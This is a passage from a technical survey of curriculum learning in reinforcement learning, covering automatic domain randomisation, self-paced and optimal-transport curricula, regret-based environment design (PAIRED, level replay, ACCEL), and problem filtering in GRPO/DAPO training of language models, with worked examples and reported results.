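2. Set the parameter to that value, draw all the others from their ranges, and run the policy.
3. Store the number of successes, and average the stored results once there are enough of them for that end.
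4. If the average is above the upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below the lower threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

Between these tests, the policy trains on parameters drawn from all the current ranges. Because the ranges grow outwards from the starting values, they usually still include the early environments.

The researchers first tested this on a simpler task in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes.

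| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day runs used the same learning settings, so comparing them is fair, although each policy had only ten trials on the real hand. The average logarithm of the range widths was 0.126 for the automatic run and at most −0.348 for the manual one, so the automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide.

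The Rubik's cube was much harder. Scrambling it fully took 43 moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. After two weeks of training, the hand averaged 1.8 moves with manual ranges and 3.8 with automatic ones. A policy that trained for months at a larger scale averaged 26.8. It completed the full sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. In these trials, sensors in the cube tracked its faces. With cameras alone, the hand averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the sequence.

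Wide ranges clearly helped on the real hand. To test whether widening them gradually was important, the researchers went back to the block and trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, taken from four different points in the automatic run. Every policy had the same amount of time. The policy with gradually widening ranges reached high performance in simulation much sooner than the others, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. This is good evidence for a curriculum over direct training, at least for learning speed.

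The fixed wide ranges included the easy environments, but probably produced them very rarely. If ten parameters vary independently and each range is twice as wide as an easy one, a random draw has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having all ten in the easy half. With many parameters, random order may therefore give the agent almost no easy practice.

This scheduler needs a reasonable starting environment and well-chosen thresholds. It also has no target distribution, so it can spend time widening a range that doesn't matter on the real hand.

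### A bandit that follows progress

The schedulers so far follow an order, or at least a direction, that someone chose in advance, but a bandit algorithm needs only a list of tasks. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The algorithm repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payouts, playing the best one so far while still trying the others. In the teacher-student method that Matiisen and colleagues proposed in 2017, the machines are tasks and the payout is learning progress.

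After training on task i, the bandit calculates the change r in the agent's score since the last time it chose that task. It then updates a running average,

Q_i ← Q_i + β(r − Q_i),

where β sets how much weight the latest change gets. Most of the time it picks the task whose Q is furthest from zero, and occasionally it picks one at random. Because the average keeps the sign of each change, random ups and downs partly cancel out.

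In the four-task example from the previous section, progress is 0 on A, 0.15 on B, 0 on C and −0.10 on D. If one choice in five is random, B gets 85% of the training and the others get 5% each. As the agent masters B, its progress there slows. Once that progress falls below 0.10, the bandit switches to D, which the agent has been forgetting, so nobody has to specify the order in advance.

The bandit can be slow to respond when a task becomes learnable. Suppose practice on B raises the success rate on A to 0.10. If A gets 5% of the training episodes, it produces one success in every 200 episodes across all tasks, so its average may stay close to zero for a long time. The bandit also favors any task on which the agent is improving, even if that task doesn't help with the target.

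### Self-paced reinforcement learning

Self-paced reinforcement learning takes the target as an input. Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from self-paced learning, which admits training examples once their loss falls below a threshold. Their scheduler chooses a distribution p over contexts, where a context might be the width and position of a gate. In the version with the fewest settings, it solves

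minimise D_KL(p ‖ μ)

subject to E_{c∼p}[J(π, c)] ≥ V_LB and D_KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

Here μ is the target distribution. The KL divergence measures how far p is from it:

D_KL(p ‖ μ) = Σ_c p(c) log(p(c)/μ(c)).

The KL divergence of the training task distribution from the target distribution is 0 when the two are the same. If the agent trains only on a task that makes up 1% of the target, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Minimising it moves training towards the target.

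J(π, c) is the expected return of the current policy π in context c. The first constraint requires the average return over the training tasks to be at least V_LB, which the designer chooses. In the second constraint, q is the distribution from the previous round, so ε limits how much the training tasks can change in one step. The limit is necessary because the scheduler estimates returns with the agent's value function, which may be badly wrong for tasks unlike the recent ones.

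Until the average return first reaches V_LB, the scheduler ignores the target and shifts training towards the tasks with the highest predicted returns. After that, it solves the problem above each round, unless the return has fallen below V_LB again, in which case it leaves the distribution unchanged until the return recovers.

Klink and colleagues tested this on the gate task, with one narrow gate as the target. Because the reward depends on the distance to the goal, an agent can get stuck in a local optimum, stopping at the wall beside the gate. In one version, the curriculum could change the gate's position and width. In another, it could also change the ground's friction. A third task was to catch a ball with a robot arm. The table shows average final rewards with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm.

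| Training tasks | Gate, two settings | Gate, three settings | Ball catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 2.37 | 2.40 | 22.1 |
| Random | 2.49 | 0.67 | – |
| Goals of intermediate difficulty | 1.63 | 0.66 | 42.6 |
| ALP-GMM, which follows progress | 5.23 | 2.43 | 46.5 |
| Self-paced | 9.01 | 8.66 | 51.6 |

On the gate task, the self-paced agents escaped the local optimum. Adding the third setting hardly affected them but cut ALP-GMM's result by more than half. Klink and colleagues suggest that methods without a target spend more time on irrelevant tasks as the number of settings grows. In ball catching, the target covered a wide range of throws, so knowing it helped less and the curricula performed more similarly.

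The result also depends on the learning algorithm. With SAC, another common algorithm, self-paced agents scored 6.56 on the two-setting gate and agents given random tasks scored 4.99. The standard errors were about 0.8 each, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### How an average can hide impossible tasks

The constraint on average return has a serious flaw, because the scheduler can meet it by mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this flaw.

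We can see this with five gates. Suppose the target distribution puts 96% of its probability on the narrowest gate, which the agent never passes, and V_LB is 0.5. If we leave out the step limit, the distribution that minimises the KL divergence is proportional to μ(c) exp(ηJ(π, c)), with η just large enough to bring the average success rate to 0.5.

| Gate | Success rate | Share of target | Training share, average of at least 0.5 | Training share, every task at least 0.5 |
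|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 1.0 | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Wide | 0.9 | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 98% |
| Narrow | 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Narrowest | 0 | 96% | 45% | 0% |

With the average constraint, the agent spends about half its time on gates it has almost mastered and 45% on one it never passes. Only 4% goes to the middle gate, where it has the most to learn. Requiring every training task to meet the threshold δ separately fixes this, as the last column shows.

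The KL divergence also doesn't account for how similar tasks are. If training starts on gates 8 units wide and the target is 1 unit wide, the halfway distribution can be half 8-unit gates and half 1-unit gates, with no widths in between. This problem didn't show up in the 2021 method because it used bell-shaped distributions, which move smoothly through the tasks in between.

CURROT, which Klink and colleagues first presented in 2022, therefore measures distance by optimal transport. If we think of a distribution as a pile of sand, the distance depends on how far we have to move the sand to turn one pile into another. In symbols, CURROT solves

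minimise W₂(p, μ)

subject to J(π, c) ≥ δ for every c with p(c) > 0, and W₂(p, q) ≤ ε.

W₂, the 2-Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the average squared distance the sand moves under the best plan. We now get gates of 4.5 halfway between gates of 8 and 1. In the table, the middle gate gets 98% because the sand for the narrow and narrowest gates moves to the nearest gate the agent can handle. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method and lowers δ over time.

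CURROT concentrates much of the training on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, where errors in the estimated returns matter most. It estimates the return on each task from recent results on similar ones, so noise can still cause false promotions. It also needs a sensible measure of the distance between tasks. Klink and colleagues tested it on a grid where the goal lay behind a long wall. The final return was 0.62 when they measured distance by the shortest path around the wall, and 0 when they measured it mostly in a straight line.

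*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced GRADIENT, which uses a simpler threshold rule. It sets a smooth path in advance from an easy starting distribution to the target, and moves a fixed step along it whenever the average return reaches a threshold. This works well if the whole path is feasible, but GRADIENT can't go around impossible tasks. In an experiment where walls made many target positions unreachable, CURROT did significantly better because it could avoid those positions.

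With both methods, all 20 runs produced a good policy on a task where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Direct training succeeded in only some runs. Agents trained with three other curriculum methods learned more slowly than those trained directly, so a poor curriculum can slow learning even on a task where other curricula help a great deal.

### Comparisons on the same tracks

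Most of these results come from the methods' inventors, on tasks they chose. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark in which simulated bodies have to cross computer-generated tracks. It includes tests for six problems, among them tracks that are mostly impossible or mostly trivial, and learners that forget. The paper compared choosing tasks at random with seven curriculum methods. It covered only methods that choose from a continuous range of tasks, so it left out the teacher-student bandit.

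The methods needed different amounts of prior knowledge. Automatic domain randomisation required a starting distribution and a definition of mastery, and self-paced learning required a starting distribution and a target. ALP-GMM required none of these and had the best results. Self-paced learning often did significantly worse than training on random tasks.

This is consistent with the gate results because the gate experiments measured skill on one narrow target, while the benchmark measured skill across all the tracks. Knowing the target gives the scheduler little guidance when the target includes every track.

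Klink and colleagues returned to the benchmark in 2023 to see whether optimal transport would fix the problem. They used two of the benchmark's settings, one with mostly impossible tracks and one with mostly trivial tracks, and compared their own runs with the 2021 results. CURROT had the highest average in both settings, and its lead over ALP-GMM was statistically significant in one. GRADIENT beat random tasks on the mostly impossible tracks but not on the mostly trivial ones.

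This is encouraging for CURROT, but the test wasn't neutral. The researchers had to add a random search for tracks the agent could already handle, and chose settings where curricula had previously beaten random tasks by a large margin. Romac and colleagues also built a harder course, Parkour, with swimmers and climbers as well as walkers. The 2021 methods largely failed to solve it.

### Keeping the old tasks

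A threshold test on the current task can't detect that the agent has forgotten an earlier one. The walkers trained on a hand-made curriculum forgot the easy tracks after the window moved to hard ones and stayed there. The usual remedy is replay, which means continuing to train on some of the old tasks. Florensa and colleagues did this with a store of earlier starting states.

*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) surveys 107 curricula for language tasks and classifies their schedulers partly by whether they keep examples in training. Some schedulers, like One-Pass, use each example in only one stage. Others, like Baby Step, never remove an example, and some train on all the examples from the start and change only their proportions. The rest remove examples, either permanently or temporarily.

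Whether a scheduler keeps or discards old material can make training very different, even with the same order and pace. Toborek and colleagues divide 67,349 sentences into five stages by length. By the third stage, both kinds of scheduler have reached the same maximum length, but one that discards old material trains only on the 13,470 sentences added in that stage. One that keeps everything draws from 40,410 sentences, so the new ones make up a third of the training.

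In the survey, the most common choice was to keep all the earlier material in training, and researchers often justified this as a way to reduce forgetting. Few had tested its effect by itself, but the success of Ding and Ye's mixed schedule in mathematics gives the practice some support.

Too much replay can cancel the benefit of the order. On the lock, suppose the scheduler keeps every earlier starting point and picks among them evenly. When there are k of them, it picks the newest once in k attempts and the agent succeeds there half the time, so the stage takes 2k attempts on average. All 20 stages take

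2(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 attempts,

which is worse than random starting points. If half of the attempts always go to the newest starting point, the total is only about 80. An agent that never forgets gains nothing from replay, so the lock exaggerates the cost. For a real agent, it still makes sense to reserve a large share of the training for the newest task.

### Harder tasks or changing estimates

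A graph showing that the average difficulty of the training tasks rises over time, which researchers often use to support an automatic curriculum, may reveal little about the scheduler. Toborek and colleagues point out that when the difficulty score depends on the current model, the score changes along with the schedule. Their survey covers only language tasks, but the problem applies at least as much to reinforcement learning, where difficulty often means the current agent's failure rate.

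Let π_t(x) be the share of training that task x gets at stage t, and d_t(x) its estimated difficulty at that stage. The average difficulty is Σ π_t(x) d_t(x), and we can split its change from one stage to the next into two parts:

Σ [π_{t+1}(x) − π_t(x)] d_t(x) + Σ π_{t+1}(x) [d_{t+1}(x) − d_t(x)].

The first sum is the effect of the scheduler choosing different tasks. The second is the effect of new difficulty estimates.

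Suppose a scheduler always divides training equally between three tasks. Early on, the agent's value function is too optimistic, and the estimated difficulties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Later, more accurate estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as it might if the scheduler were choosing harder tasks, even though the scheduler has changed nothing. The average could also rise this way if the agent forgot what it had learned.

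Conversely, the average failure rate can stay flat while the agent improves. For example, an agent fails 40% of the time on level 3 and would fail 70% of the time on level 4. The scheduler moves it to level 4, and after some practice it fails 40% of the time there too. The harder level adds 0.3 to the average and the agent's improvement subtracts 0.3, so the graph is flat. A scheduler that keeps the success rate steady will always produce a flat graph, however much harder the tasks become.

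Toborek and colleagues therefore recommend reporting changes in the estimates separately from the schedule. One way is to score the tasks from every stage with the same frozen copy of the agent. Another is to plot a physical property that doesn't depend on the agent, as Klink and colleagues did in 2023 for a task where the agent had to stop within a certain distance of a goal. CURROT and GRADIENT kept reducing the allowed distance during training, while the other curricula still allowed fairly large distances near the end.

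## Choosing training environments so that skills carry over to new ones

In tasks such as opening a lock or passing through a narrow gate, the scheduler has a known target. But often nobody knows exactly what an agent will face, as when a walking robot meets ground that its designers never simulated. The agent then has to generalise, which is usually measured with a zero-shot test, where it tries new environments without further training. Of the several methods that choose training environments for this purpose, the better ones usually beat uniform random sampling when given the same amount of computation, but random sampling from a well-chosen mix of difficulties can come close.

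### Random environments, impossible environments and regret

The baseline is plain domain randomisation, which draws each training environment, called a level, uniformly at random from those a program can generate. It doesn't score or schedule levels, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes its strong results in robotics and in controlling the plasma inside experimental fusion reactors.

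Random levels rarely have much structure. For example, walls scattered over a grid usually make a cluttered room rather than a maze. One alternative is to train an adversary to build the levels on which the agent does worst. But the adversary's surest way to make the agent fail is to wall off the goal, and the agent can't learn from a level that is impossible to solve.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing levels by regret instead. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

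regret(π, θ) = V_θ(π*) − V_θ(π),

where V_θ is the expected return on that level and π* is the best policy for it. On an impossible level the best policy fails too, so the regret is 0. It is also 0 on a level the agent has mastered, and on the coin flip from the earlier example, where nobody can win more than half the time.

A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. Suppose a generator produces 90% open rooms, 1% mazes and 9% impossible levels, and we compare two policies by their success rates.

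| Policy | Open rooms | Mazes | Impossible levels | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Generalist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.05 |

Domain randomisation favours the specialist, because mazes hardly affect the average. The two tie under an adversary that minimises success, because the lowest success rate is 0 for both. Minimax regret favours the generalist, even though its average success is four points lower. That choice is sensible if we don't know how common mazes will be in use.

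Dennis and colleagues also proved that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does too. The proof requires the gap in reward between success and failure to be larger than any difference in reward among successes or among failures.

### PAIRED: a designer and two agents

Computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, trains a designer that builds the levels, a protagonist, which is the agent we care about, and an antagonist, which substitutes for the best policy.

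1. The designer builds a level one object at a time. In a maze, it places the agent first, then the goal, then the walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the designer and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

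If neither agent can reach the goal, the regret estimate is 0, so the designer gains nothing from impossible levels. If quick solutions earn more reward, the designer gains most from the easiest level that the protagonist can't solve. For example, if the antagonist gets 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one, and the protagonist fails on both, the short maze gives the higher regret. Once the protagonist learns to solve short mazes, the designer has to build longer ones.

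The antagonist's limited skill is useful because the estimated regret is positive only on levels that another learner can already solve at least once. True regret is highest on solvable levels where the agent always fails, and these could be far too hard to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues tested agents on hand-made mazes, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. On the maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a pure adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random levels in none. On the one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in only nine of 50 attempts (18%), so the exact rate is uncertain, and the other agents never succeeded. Training on random levels was enough for simpler layouts.

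The designer turned out to be hard to train. It gets its reward only after it has finished the level and both agents have tried it, so it is hard to tell which wall helped. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, on simulated racing tracks, the designer often exploited accidental differences between the two agents, producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports results comparable with those of later methods after adding rewards for more varied behaviour and having one agent imitate the other.

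### Prioritized Level Replay: keeping the useful random levels

In *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), a random generator supplies the levels instead of a designer, and the algorithm selects which ones to play again.

1. At the start of each episode, choose at random between a new level and a stored one.
2. After the episode, score the level by how wrong the agent's value predictions were.
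3. Rank all stored levels by score.
4. When replaying, favour levels with a high rank and levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time.

The score is positive value loss with absolute values, so that outcomes worse than predicted count as well. The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ)P_S(i) + ρP_C(i).

P_S(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), so a small β concentrates replay on the top-ranked levels. P_C(i) is proportional to the level's staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last played it. Staleness matters because a level's score describes the agent as it was when it last played that level. Here is how two settings would divide replay between four stored levels.

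| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | β = 1, ρ = 0.3 | β = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 30 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 140 | 29% | 7% |

The last column uses the settings that Jiang and colleagues chose for Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated video games. These settings make replay almost greedy, so the agent mostly replays the highest-scoring level until that level's score drops below another's.

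On each of the 16 Procgen games, agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then played levels they had never seen. Over ten runs per game, the average test return with replay was 28% higher than with uniform sampling of the same levels, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. The teacher-student bandit, which follows changes in return, gained only 3%. Replay computed its scores from episodes the agent was already playing, so it used no more experience than uniform sampling. It outperformed uniform sampling only when it used both the scores and staleness.

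Altering the game's images during training, a standard remedy for overfitting, gave a 30% gain by itself and a 76% gain when combined with replay. Choosing better levels therefore seems to fix a different problem than altering the images does.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium of the PAIRED training game, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist then has a minimax regret policy, provided that the designer and the antagonist also could not do better by changing their strategies together. If we treat those two as a single player, the game is zero-sum because any regret they gain is the protagonist's loss, and the result follows from the minimax theorem.

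In 2021, Jiang and colleagues extended the guarantee to level replay. Suppose a share q of the training levels have the highest true regret and the rest are random. At equilibrium, the agent's worst regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the levels are random, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If every training level is a replayed one, the margin is 0.

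Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training the agent on new random levels and used them only to find levels worth storing. This robust version did better on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks, even though the agent learned from fewer episodes. However, it still uses compute to simulate the episodes used only to score levels.

Training may never reach the equilibrium, because several learners that keep adapting to one another can cycle through strategies instead of converging. The theorem also assumes true regret, while the algorithms use rough estimates of it.

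Even when regret is measured exactly, always training on the levels with the highest regret can stall learning. Suppose a level has two identical doors, only one of which leads to the goal, and the agent may open only one. The best policy for each version of this level opens the correct door and gets 1, but an agent that can't tell the versions apart can at best get 0.5 on both. No training can remove the remaining regret of 0.5. A maze that the agent solves 60% of the time has a regret of only 0.4, so a curriculum that always picks the highest regret will never include it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning does stall early in this way and proposed a refined objective under which it continues.

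### ACCEL: editing levels that were hard

Replay can only keep levels that the random generator produces, and the generator may almost never produce a good maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which builds complicated levels gradually.

1. Begin with very simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Train the agent on a stored level with high estimated regret.
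3. Make a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing walls.
4. Let the agent try the edited level without learning from it, and store the level if its estimated regret is high.

The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, so levels close to a useful one are often useful too. Sometimes one new wall will seal off the goal, but such a level should get a low score and drop out.

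Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on small mazes and tested them on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. Over five training runs, ACCEL agents succeeded in an average of 53% of attempts and agents trained with robust level replay in 25%, while all the other methods failed. The successful agents had roughly learned to follow the left-hand wall, which works in any maze of this type.

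They also trained two-legged walkers, with ten runs per method. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the walkers succeeded.

| Test terrain | Robust level replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Gaps | 20 | 58 | 61 |
| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Extreme mixtures of obstacles | 1 | 2 | 12 |

An ablation, which removed parts of the method, showed that editing random levels was enough to improve on plain replay. Starting from simple levels helped further and was especially important for the walkers.

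These comparisons gave each method the same number of policy updates, but the number of simulated steps varied by method. In the main walking experiment, runs took roughly one to two billion steps, and ACCEL's took 2.07 billion. Some of the other agents may have had only half as much experience as ACCEL's, but that probably doesn't explain gaps as wide as those on stumps and rough ground.

### What the regret estimates select

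Rutherford and colleagues questioned whether these methods select levels by regret. They measured how often the current agent solved the levels that each method had stored for replay. The table gives averages over training. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Level replay, by positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Level replay, by best return so far | 0.84 | 0.02 |
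| ACCEL, by positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, by best return so far | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Random levels selected for learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the stored levels were hardly more useful than random ones. Fewer of them were levels the agent always failed, but most were levels it had already mastered, where true regret is close to 0.

Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the regret estimates follow success rate rather than regret. The stored levels support this better than the direct test does, since that test used a single trained robot and the estimate based on the best return so far correlated only slightly with success rate. Choosing maps by regret still seems sound, because choosing the solvable maps with the lowest success rate is close to choosing by true regret, and it had worked well for the single robot.

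Their own method, sampling for learnability, succeeded most clearly with four robots sharing a map. Over five runs, it beat every other method, while level replay and ACCEL failed to beat random levels. However, the methods had equal numbers of policy updates, not equal computing time, and on the same type of graphics card, sampling for learnability took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. In a set of grid puzzles with changing rules, sampling for learnability beat level replay with equal computing time. In ordinary mazes, the methods performed similarly on hand-made tests, and it was ahead only on each agent's hardest levels.

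The random baseline in these experiments was strong because Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm for random levels and then used the same settings for every method. They also tried giving equal priority to all levels that the agent solved only some of the time. This did worse than prioritizing by learnability but beat the regret-based methods on robot navigation and on the rule puzzles. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out mastered and impossible levels rather than from the exact formula.

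### Bigger collections, and limits in the learner

Kinetix, the collection of physics puzzles mentioned earlier, is a broader test. In every puzzle, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of these puzzles for training and made 74 by hand for testing. In early experiments, neither level replay nor ACCEL did better than choosing puzzles at random, so they used sampling for learnability. After five billion steps, their agent solved most of the small hand-made puzzles and some of the medium ones, but it improved only slowly on the large ones. After extra training on individual hard puzzles, it also solved some that an agent trained from scratch made no progress on. Practice on a broad range of tasks can therefore make a hard task learnable, even when nobody chose those tasks to lead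 up to it.

Results on Kinetix depend heavily on the learner as well as the levels. In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found higher returns with level replay than with random puzzles after two billion steps. They limited the learner's weights and changed how it predicted returns, which also improved ACCEL and sampling for learnability, including on hand-made puzzles, without extra steps.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that agents trained with standard settings stop improving on Kinetix before ten billion steps. They attributed this to policy updates that were too large for the noisy data behind them, which made the agent jump around a local optimum. Collecting data from more than a million environments at once reduced both the noise and the size of the updates, and the agent kept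 improving up to a trillion steps. An agent that stops improving may therefore not need a better curriculum.

Other recent work changes how levels are scored or where they come from. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, particularly in large environments. Its method gives the designer more frequent rewards and uses a new regret estimate, and its advantage grows with the size of the environment. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies level replay inside a learned world model, a neural network that simulates the environment. This can supply levels where nobody has written a generator, but a large value error might then reflect a mistake in the simulation rather than a gap in the agent's skill. MAESTRO chooses the opponent along with the environment.

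### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) make the most direct comparison with random sampling in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen methods, using five runs each. On a given robot, every method had the same number of training steps, including any steps spent only on scoring levels. The exception was PAIRED, whose antagonist doubled the amount of simulation.

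A level combined slopes, stairs, gaps, blocks and uneven ground, and the researchers could make it easier by shrinking these features towards flat ground. Besides the usual random baseline, they included two others, one that used only easy levels and one that shrank each level by a random amount, so that difficulties were mixed in no particular order. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on structured terrain absent from training.

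| Training levels | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Random, easy | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Promotion by success | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| Robust level replay | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| Level replay by learnability | 55.9 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
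| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |

Training on a random mix of difficulties worked better than training only on full-difficulty levels for all five robots, and better than robust level replay for four of them. With only the usual random baseline for comparison, gains that come from including easier levels would have looked like gains from the curricula.

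The better curricula still improved on the random mixture for some robots. Promotion by success raises the difficulty of a patch of terrain when at least half the robots on it succeed, and lowers it when they don't get far. It clearly beat the mixture on Go1 and Barkour and roughly matched it on the other three robots. ACCEL had a higher average than the mixture on four robots. These methods also change how much practice each difficulty gets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. No method was best on every robot, so someone with a new robot could easily pick one that does no better than the mixture.

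Training only at full difficulty did poorly even when the test used random full-difficulty levels. It was significantly worse than the best method on all five robots. On Go1, the best method was promotion by success, which solved 19.1% of the test levels. This is good evidence that starting with easier terrain helps, at least within a fixed training budget. On Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training ended after a billion steps, so the ranking could change in longer runs.

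Testing only on levels from the training generator can hide differences in how well skills carry over. On random levels from that generator, at a quarter of full difficulty, Go1 robots trained only on easy terrain did about as well as those trained by promotion, with success rates of 61.6% and 62.3%. On the unfamiliar structured terrain, those trained by promotion led by 7.2 percentage points.

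## Curricula for language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answers. A model learns nothing from a problem that it always fails or always solves, so many recent methods select problems that it solves only some of the time. These methods often speed up training. But if the training problems already include plenty that the model can solve, sorting them from easy to hard seems to make little difference to the final result.

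### Comparing attempts at one problem

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. The reward is sparse, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To judge whether an attempt went better than expected, PPO trains a second network that predicts the return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without this network. The model tries the same problem G times, and GRPO compares the attempts with each other:

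A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. A_i is called the advantage. Training makes what the model wrote in attempt i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one of eight attempts is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. But if all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

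We can work out how often this happens. If the model's success rate on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of no signal is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
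| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time gives no signal as often as one that it solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, more and more problems become too easy to be useful.

### Discarding problems without a signal

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem. The share of problems that the model got right on every attempt kept rising, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update. They addressed this with dynamic sampling, which discards every problem whose attempts are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full.

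Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's average score over 32 tries on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes to GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, though, so the gain is between two and three problems.

The discarded problems would have added nothing to the gradient, so the benefit comes from replacing them, which takes extra attempts. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 passes the filter about 15% of the time, so one usable group of 16 takes 108 attempts on average. Yu and colleagues still report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates.

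*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter for discarding most hard problems without learning from them, and gives those problems more attempts instead. By the formula above, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 64 raises the chance of a signal at p = 0.01 from 15% to 47%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems.

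*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM* (2025) describes a run in which accuracy peaked around step 75, and the model then did worse with dynamic sampling than without it. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can filter out the correct answers to a problem and leave only bad ones to compare. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or discards all the attempts at a problem together, so the cause of the decline remains unclear.

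### A target difficulty that follows the success rate

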